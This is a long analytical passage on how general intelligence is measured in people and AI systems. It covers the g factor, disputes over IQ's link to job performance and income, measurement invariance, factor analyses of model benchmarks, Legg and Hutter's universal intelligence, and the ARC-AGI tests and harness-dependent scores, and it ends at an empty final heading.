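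A newer version, process overlap theory, is less random. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, each test question requires several processes. Some are specific to one subject, while others, such as those that control attention, are useful in many. Scores correlate because different questions often require the same widely useful processes, even though no single process is necessary for every question. On this view, "general intelligence" is a convenient name for a set of processes. A machine built from different processes might not show the same pattern.

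Abilities might also help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and the reasoning practiced there may help with reading. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) reports that data generated from a densely connected network of this sort showed a *g* factor, even though no part of the network corresponded to it.

Others regard *g* as only a statistical summary. *A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) gives socioeconomic status as the standard example of such a measure. A person's education, job, neighborhood and salary make up their status rather than result from it. If *g* is like this, it can still be useful for prediction, but it cannot explain why someone solves a problem.

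The correlations are among the best-established results in psychology, but they don't show which of these explanations is right, because very different minds could produce the same correlations.

The *g* factor describes differences between people, so even if *g* is a real capacity, it is not the same as general intelligence in the sense of being able to handle a wide range of problems. If everyone in a country had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g* factor, yet each person could still learn a language, raise a child or run a shop. Intelligence tests also leave out most of what nearly all adults can do. Similarly, the *g*-like factors that researchers have found in the scores of AI models describe differences between models, not the range of problems that any one model can handle.

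In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose defining a model's generality as its expected performance across a distribution of tasks, instead of looking for a hidden trait. This avoids the dispute over *g*, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Weighting jobs raises the same difficulty.

### Test scores and job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of hiring research in which general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance, and this became one of the most cited findings in the field. The number came from Hunter's analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which American employment offices used. The observed correlation in the early studies of that test averaged only about 0.25, and statistical corrections made up the difference.

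One correction adjusts for unreliable measures of job performance. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Random error in the ratings lowers the observed correlation between intelligence and performance, so researchers divide that correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, this raises the correlation by 29%.

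The other correction is for range restriction. A study of job performance can include only people who were hired, and if the employer chose those with high test scores, everyone in the study will have similar scores. The test will then seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had made this second correction far too large. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 60% of its original value, and a large correction is reasonable. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested people who already had the job and had been chosen in some other way, such as by interview. If interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores, hiring the top half by interview leaves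 the standard deviation of the test scores at 92% of its original value, so the correction should be less than 10%.

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers in all kinds of jobs instead. This implied that the scores within each study had only 67% of the applicants' spread. For the figure to be that low, almost every employer would have had to hire by a nearly identical test and reject most applicants. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the figure was 94%. Sackett and colleagues combined several analyses, whose observed correlations averaged 0.24. They corrected this average only for unreliable ratings, dividing it by √0.60 to get about 0.31.

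The figure is lower still in recent research. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and found an observed correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. In a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues say this may be because manufacturing jobs dominated the older studies, whereas many employers now also judge people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on the abilities these tests measure.

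### Is a supervisor's rating the right measure?

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the older, higher estimates. They argue that supervisors see only part of an employee's work and that office politics affects their ratings. When the US military watched people carry out tasks from their jobs, test scores predicted the results much better, with corrected correlations of 0.44 for a general qualifying test and 0.55 for combinations of mental tests. Cucina and Hayes also note that reasoning scores correlated at about 0.27 with accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target, and argue that it would be strange if reasoning mattered more for shooting than for most jobs.

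Sackett and colleagues reply that a hands-on test measures what people can do at their best. A soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner with a checklist will probably try hard, but performance over a year also depends on how hard the soldier usually tries. Cucina and Hayes doubt that people always try their hardest in these tests, because test-takers often know the results are only for research.

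The two sides are partly measuring different things. Hands-on tests measure competence more directly, while supervisors' ratings better reflect what an employer values, which may include reliability and good manners. Mental tests seem to predict competence better than they predict ratings. The dispute over the corrections also continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) defends the continued use of such tests in hiring.

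Whichever estimate is right, tests tied to a particular job now appear to do at least as well as general ones. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* lists correlations with job performance of 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of the work itself and 0.31 for mental ability. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, do best at 0.42. But an employer cannot test job knowledge in someone who has never done the job. Sackett and colleagues still consider mental ability the best available predictor for choosing people to train, which fits the idea that general ability matters most when the work is unfamiliar. However, nobody has yet rechecked the training estimates for the same error.

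### What a correlation of 0.31 means

A correlation of 0.31 means that test scores account for about 10% of the variation in job performance, because 0.31 squared is about 0.10. The rest depends on other factors, such as experience, effort, health and the quality of the manager.

The figure is easier to picture as a guessing game. Two people do the same kind of job, and someone who knows only which of them performs better has to guess which has the higher IQ. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of guessing correctly is

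*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For 0.31 this gives 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The older estimate of 0.51 would give 67%.

A guess about one person's IQ is just as uncertain. Suppose someone performs better than 84% of people in the same job, and the average IQ in that job is 100. The best guess for this person is about 105, with roughly a one in three chance that the true figure is below 90 or above 119. Without information about performance, the best guess would be 100 and the corresponding range would be 85 to 115, which is only slightly wider.

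A weak correlation can still help an employer who hires thousands of people, because small advantages add up over many decisions. It is much less useful for judging a single worker or machine.

### Test scores and income

Strenze's dissertation includes his 2007 analysis of studies that measured people's intelligence first and their success later. The most suitable studies tested people before age 19 and recorded their success after age 29. The table compares the results with the estimates for job performance and shows how often someone would win the guessing game.

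| Compared with test scores | Correlation | Variation explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Occupational status | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| Job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Job performance, Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Job performance, this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Income | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

Including the less suitable studies lowers the correlation with income to 0.20, across 31 samples and 58,758 people. The correlation varies widely with age, from 0.01 for people in their early twenties to 0.20 in their late twenties and 0.31 in their late thirties. Many able people in their early twenties are still studying or have just started work, so measuring earnings only at that age would make intelligence look unrelated to pay. A figure in a Macmillan textbook shows a correlation of 0.30 from Jay Zagorsky's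 study of 7,403 Americans, which is at the high end of these results.

Pay also depends on the country. Strenze compares surveys of adults' skills and earnings in 22 countries. After allowing for sex and work experience, numerical ability made the most difference to income in the United States and among the least in Norway and Sweden. The same skill adds less to income in Sweden than in the United States, so differences in income partly reflect how societies set wages rather than how able people are.

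### Does ability cause the success?

A correlation between test scores and income doesn't show that higher intelligence causes higher income. Strenze discusses an alternative explanation, that children from prosperous homes get both higher scores and better jobs because of their upbringing. People's income correlates at 0.20 with their parents' income, and also at 0.20 with their own intelligence. But in many studies, test scores still predict success after researchers control for parents' education, occupation and income. Family background also still matters after they control for test scores, so each probably has some effect of its own.

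Other critics think that schools and employers create part of the link by using tests and credentials to decide who gets ahead. American universities have long used admission tests such as the SAT, whose scores correlate strongly with IQ, and many employers require a degree. A high scorer may get a better-paid job because of the degree, even if someone without one could do the work just as well. In 2000 Charles Tittle and Thomas Rotolo found that IQ and income were more closely related in American states where employers tested more of their staff. Strenze found only a slight and statistically unreliable difference when he compared individuals, and he warns that the data in both studies had serious problems.

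A rough calculation suggests that most of the link between test scores and income could pass through education. Test scores correlate at 0.56 with education, and in another analysis education correlates at 0.29 with income. If intelligence affected income only by helping people get more schooling, test scores and income would correlate at 0.56 × 0.29, or about 0.16, compared with the 0.20 that Strenze found. The calculation doesn't show whether employers pay for the diploma, for what students learned or for the ability that helped them graduate. To the extent that they pay for the diploma, income is even weaker evidence of ability than the correlation suggests.

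Pay is thus a weak guide to people's test scores, even though people have similar brains and learn in similar ways. A defender of economic measures could answer that this similarity is a kind of range restriction. Almost everyone with a job can talk, plan and learn new tasks, so studies of workers compare people who are all generally intelligent. Machines vary much more, from pocket calculators to language models, so their usefulness might track general ability more closely. But developers can train a machine specially for the tasks that pay best, which might instead weaken the link.

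## Do human intelligence tests carry over to machines?

An intelligence test covers perhaps a dozen kinds of task, and few of them matter in themselves, since hardly anyone repeats strings of digits or arranges blocks for a living. People's scores help predict how well they do other tasks because human abilities are correlated. A machine's score is equally informative only if abilities are correlated in the same way in machines.

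### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the condition that has to hold measurement invariance. A given score must mean the same level of ability in every group that takes the test:

P(*X* = *x* | *θ*, *G*) = P(*X* = *x* | *θ*)

Here *X* is the score, *θ* is the ability, *G* is the group the test-taker belongs to, and the vertical bar means "given". Once a tester knows someone's ability, learning their group should not change the predicted score. An arithmetic test written in English breaks this rule for people still learning English, because they will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic.

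The rule can fail for a machine that has seen the questions before. Suppose a person and a language model are equally good at number series, and each can solve half of the questions that are new to them. On a test of 20 questions, the person gets about 10 right. But 12 of the questions were in the model's training text and it has memorized the answers, so it gets those 12 right and about half of the other 8, for a total of about 16. If the average human score is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, the person has an IQ of about 100 on this test and the model has an IQ of about 130.

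A score can also mislead even when every question is new. Suppose general ability is the average of ten separate abilities, on a scale where a typical adult scores 100 on each, and the test samples three of them. A model that scores 150 on those three and 80 on the other seven averages 101, about the same as the typical adult, but its test score is 150. If the test had sampled three of the other seven, its score would have been 80. An adult's score would change much less, because people's abilities are more even.

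In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo concludes that human tests lack measurement invariance beyond adult humans, which means that a score may not reflect the same ability in a machine, or even a child, as it does in an adult.

### A short program with an average IQ

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University showed that a machine's IQ score can be a very poor guide to its general intelligence. They wrote a program of about 960 lines that recognized common types of IQ question, such as number series, and had a routine for each. It scored close to 100, the human average, on several published IQ tests but could do nothing else.

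In 2011, after IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests instead. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They agreed that IQ tests were a better guide than chess or quiz shows, but pointed out that a simple program had already done well on some IQ tests. They also argued that the tests depend on assumptions about the people who take them. The "yet" in the title left room for tests with a mathematical basis that would apply to any kind of test-taker.

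Hernández-Orallo later wrote that whenever researchers obtained a new type of IQ problem, they soon built a system that excelled at it but could do nothing beyond the test. Each new type took them less time but more computing power. Language models have weakened this objection, because one model can now attempt almost any written test without special programming, though developers can still train it for a particular test.

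### What human tests leave out

Test designers have no reason to ask a question that everyone can answer, because it would add one point to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis argues that human tests therefore leave out the most basic abilities, which testers can take for granted in people but not in machines. In one of his examples, a program might be able to answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?"

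Human intelligence tests don't measure common sense. They also don't measure whether people know the limits of their own knowledge, since no test gives marks for answering "I don't know". Testers also assume that certain abilities go together. Anyone who can translate English into good French can answer questions in French, but Davis notes that a translation program could not. People find it easier to understand a picture than to draw one, whereas for computers drawing was often easier.

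Davis's examples date from about 2020, and current chatbots can handle the watermelon example. The argument still holds, because newer models have had other gaps that no examination for adults would reveal. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported results on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its high scores in reasoning and coding.

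A jagged profile like this causes trouble for employers as well as psychologists. A truck driver's examiner does not check whether the candidate can understand an order from the boss, so a company that gives a machine the same test may not discover that the machine lacks this ability until it has started work.

### A common factor across models

Abilities might still correlate to some extent in machines. To find out, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then look for a common factor, as Spearman did with people.

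*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes the early studies. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and others analyzed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac thought this factor looked more like achievement than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of a flexible ability to solve new problems.

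Newer studies also find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%, so by this measure models have a stronger general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used July 2026 scores for 96 model versions that had all taken the same 12 benchmarks, and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks.

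The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this regularity. As Zhu notes, Anson Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale in 2025 by combining 38 benchmarks. Their method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts the model's score as

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. But two models with the same *C* have the same predicted score on every benchmark, so the index cannot show that one is better at mathematics and the other at reading charts. Epoch tested models on its own work and found such a difference between two that were nearly tied on the index.

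Most of the benchmarks in these studies also consist of text. Zhu left out the only one with images because too few models had been tested on it. A factor common to a dozen written tests is weak evidence about abilities that none of them measures, such as counting the loops in a tangle.

### General ability or more training?

A general factor can appear even if a model's abilities don't depend on one another. Suppose that grammar and chess skills are unrelated among models of the same size, but that each correlates at 0.8 with size, because developers train larger models on more text, which makes them better at everything. The two skills will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a factor analysis will find a general factor that only reflects size. Human intelligence research has no close equivalent, since people vary far less in number of neurons and amount of schooling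 than models do in size and training data.

Kearns tested this explanation on 19 reasoning and language tasks, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. If size had been the only common cause, it would have fallen to about zero.

Kearns nonetheless regards the dominant factor as mostly a stand-in for size. In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and allows for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%, two factors instead accounted for 41% and 36%. But Kearns found almost the same split when allowing for the leveling off and ignoring size. The split is therefore better evidence about how researchers should scale scores than about the effect of size.

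Developers of recent models rarely publish their size, so other researchers have used release dates instead. Zhu found that date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and that removing its effect lowered the factor's share by 15 percentage points. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the largest component explained 90% of the variation across 19 models, and 77% after a similar correction for date. Something other than date links the scores, but it need not be a general ability. Some companies have more money, better data and more skilled engineers than others, and these advantages raise many scores at once.

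Researchers could separate the explanations by experiment. They could train many models of the same size on the same amount of text, varying only the mixture of subjects, and see whether the models that did well on one test still did well on others. They could also train a model further in one subject and test it on unrelated ones. If a general ability is behind the scores, the model should improve somewhat in those subjects too.

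*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses a less direct test. If the general factor reflects how models work, the correlations that remain after removing it should stay the same as new models arrive, but some changed. Among models released in the year to March 2024, the remaining scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.13 over the next six months. A negative correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science lasted through both periods, which the paper takes as a sign of a real trade-off. But each period had at most eight models, and the method produces negative correlations by itself. When all five tests count about equally, removing the general factor leaves five numbers that add up to roughly zero for each model. Such numbers correlate at about −0.25 on average, close to the paper's average of −0.24.

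The cause matters most when developers start to specialize. As long as every company improves its models at everything together, a few tests can predict results on the rest, whatever the cause. If a company instead concentrates on the subjects in those few tests, its scores on them will rise but will no longer predict how its models do on the others.

### Questions that are easy for people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models the kind of question that ordinary tests leave out, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also counted how many families each model solved, which required it to answer all four versions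 correctly on each of four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models solved 86% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on single tries but solved only 63% of families.

Some fall is unavoidable, because a model with a 1% chance of error on each answer would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. The five best models got about 3% of answers wrong. If those errors had been spread randomly, the models would have solved only about 60% of families, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions.

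The result does not show that people are more consistent than these models. Four people each answered one question from each family once, without a calculator, and were right 90.8% of the time. Someone with that accuracy whose slips were random would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their slips also cluster, but the researchers did not test them repeatedly. They had also dropped any family if fewer than three of the four people solved its original question, which raised the human score.

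People and models did badly on different kinds of question, which matters more for measurement invariance. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between their accuracies was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. No single scale of difficulty can fit both groups if the hardest questions for one are among the easiest for the other.

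The way Kelly and colleagues chose questions may partly explain this reversal. They kept a question only if at least one model had failed it in an early trial. Models may fail on a simple picture, but a logic puzzle has to be fairly intricate before a model fails it, so this rule may have made the logic questions harder for people too. Because of the rule, the scores also understate how well models do on everyday questions.

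Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. It raised the share of visual families that Gemini 4 Carbon solved only from 67% to 70%, while the share of mathematical and symbolic families rose from 55% to 98%. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, which suggests it was remembering an answer instead of working it out.

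Such weaknesses can shrink quickly, so a list of things that every person can do and machines cannot needs frequent revision. Claude Fable 5.1 solved half of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, solved 74%.

### The case for a human scale

Human tests still have advantages. Psychologists have spent decades checking what these tests measure, as Davis acknowledges, while many AI benchmarks came with no evidence of validity. A good result is also informative without measurement invariance, because a model that solves number series it has never seen has shown that it can solve such problems. Separate evidence is needed only to infer a general ability.

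The term "human-level" also requires a comparison with humans. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a forum post, objects to definitions that require an AGI to do everything any human can do, because almost no individual would qualify. It proposes a standard based on what the average person can do on a computer. One reader suggested using the median person after a month of training. Another replied that humanity's interesting achievements come from abilities most people lack, so the threshold shouldn't be set at the average. Testers would need to know how people perform on the same tasks to settle any of this, and well-studied human tests already provide that information.

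The human scale stops being useful when a machine goes far beyond the human range. Suppose people can repeat 7 digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A program that repeats 100 digits would have an IQ of 100 + 15 × 93, or 1,495, on this task. The number is so large only because people differ so little. Hernández-Orallo recommends comparing machines with humans only as a last resort, and then using the whole distribution of human results instead of the average. He prefers new tests whose scale does not depend on who takes them.

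### Difficulty scales for each ability

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain their method in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* by comparing it to high jumping, which already has such a scale. An athlete who can clear two meters will probably fail at three, and we can predict this without knowing how other athletes did. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts would be much less useful, because that figure leaves out how high the bar was.

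To set the height of the bar, they wrote descriptions of how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities, from level 0 (not needed) to level 5 (a very high level). Two language models then rated about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers discarded two abilities on which the raters did not agree, including attention, and merged the rest into eight groups. For a question that needs only one ability, the chance of success *p* follows

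log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *c* − *d*

where *c* is the system's level, *d* is the question's level and *α* is the same for every system. If *α* is 0 and *c* is 3, the system answers 73% of level 2 questions correctly, 50% at level 3 and 27% at level 4. When a question needs several abilities, the formula gives most weight to the one in which the system falls furthest short.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six models, all older than the current best. On average the models scored 5.6 for factual knowledge and 4.0 for language, but only 2.0 for planning actions and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. The 410 employees they surveyed put planning among the abilities that matter in almost every kind of work. A profile like this is more informative than an IQ, because an employer can see which tasks a model is likely to fail.

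The scales still need a lot of testing. None of the questions reached level 5 on any ability, so a score of 5.6 is an extrapolation. Level 4 in planning and level 4 in language may not be equally demanding, so it is risky to compare scores for different abilities within a profile. The researchers chose the levels partly by guessing how many adults could meet each one, and have not yet checked those guesses against people's results. Language models rated the questions, and their ratings may reflect what makes a question hard for a person but miss what makes it hard for a machine.

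Dhar and colleagues also want the measure to account for difficulty. Two systems can each answer half of a set of questions, one by solving all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, the other by succeeding and failing at every level. They call the first more general because its successes stop at a clear level of difficulty, so an employer can predict where it will fail. But a system that solved only trivial problems would also be predictable in this way, so their measure has to come with a second figure for the difficulty of the problems a system can solve.

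## Can tests built for machines measure general intelligence directly?

Some researchers have designed measures specifically for machines, so that scores need not depend on how people differ from one another. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract of these measures. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses this definition as a formula.

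### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

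An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in every environment in *E*, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of complexity.

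For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.25 | 0.27 |

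The generalist barely wins, although it does far better in two of the three environments. If its reward in the simplest one fell from 0.5 to 0.4, its score would be 0.24 and it would lose. The full formula is also biased toward simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

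Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. Someone could accept Occam's razor as a guide to which explanation is true and still doubt that success in simple environments is better evidence of intelligence than success in complex ones.

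The measure rates narrow machines sensibly, which many economic measures do not. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program learns at least a little in very many environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Testers could instead generate environments at random and try the agent in a sample of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test of this kind. Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test, the C-Test, which uses a computable version of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Its questions look like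 those in an IQ test, but each has a calculated difficulty. The sequence *a, d, g, j* (the answer is *m*) has a complexity of 9, and *c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d* (the answer is *d*) has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs whose lengths determine complexity. The measure avoids favoring human abilities, but it favors whatever this machine can describe briefly. Suppose that a different machine needs one bit instead of two to describe the simplest environment in the example, and the others stay the same. The specialist now scores 0.50 and the generalist 0.39, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter knew of this problem but expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.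 Hutter later became more pessimistic, and Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would do especially well on a test built for machines. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as high as a person.

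### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought a useful measure of intelligence had to take people as its reference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much it practiced and how much the tasks differ from that practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practice an unfamiliar game for the same time, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent.

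On this definition, skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it unlimited training data. Chollet's example, a less extreme version of Block's lookup table, is a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough examples, it could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it could not play a different one.

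Chollet also explains why people are tempted to judge machines by skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn something else. In the 1970s many researchers therefore expected a chess champion to need the whole range of human thought, but Deep Blue reached that level with methods specific to chess. Likewise, a machine's success on a work test is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the machine learned the work without special preparation.

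Some philosophers and computer scientists would separate efficiency from intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge who learns new skills slowly may still reason better about a difficult case than a student who learns quickly. Legg and Hutter did not take computing power into account. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. But like Chollet, they thought that learning quickly from little experience matters, and their formula rewards it. Chollet claims only that his definition helps researchers build better tests, not that it is the one true definition.

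His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on colored grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the knowledge that psychologists think infants have or soon develop, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and what small numbers and basic shapes are. Language models did poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 until late 2024, when systems that reason step by step made rapid progress on it. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

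Some of this progress may come from practice. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, did not tell Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think which number stood for which color, but the model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Developers could also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, until few of the real ones were unfamiliar. The model would then do well through practice, which the test is meant to rule out.

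### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. A player might press a key, see a shape move and guess that it is the character they control. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones. The games contain no words or familiar symbols and are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help.

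The score for a level is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the machine needed, with a cap on the credit for beating people. A machine that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and testers stop the machine when it has used about five times as many actions as people need. A machine that completed every level just within this limit would score about 4%. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, so they were not merely slow but must have left most levels unfinished.

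| Date | Model | Standard harness | Highest score with any harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These are ARC Prize's scores on games that developers cannot see in advance. The November figures for the standard harness come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

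The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

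Many news reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement in about two months. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

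ARC Prize originally planned to publish official scores without any harness, reasoning that a future AGI should not need outside help. It had good reason to distrust harnesses that people write for particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got their score in July by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. But they used the public games, which are easier and can be studied by developers in advance.

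The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no information about the games. People do not forget their reasoning after every move, so a test that makes a model do so puts it at a disadvantage no human player had. The higher score is therefore the better estimate of what the whole system can do, while the lower one measures how well the model does with only its own notes. Burnell and colleagues also favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and they recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

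### What a perfect score would mean

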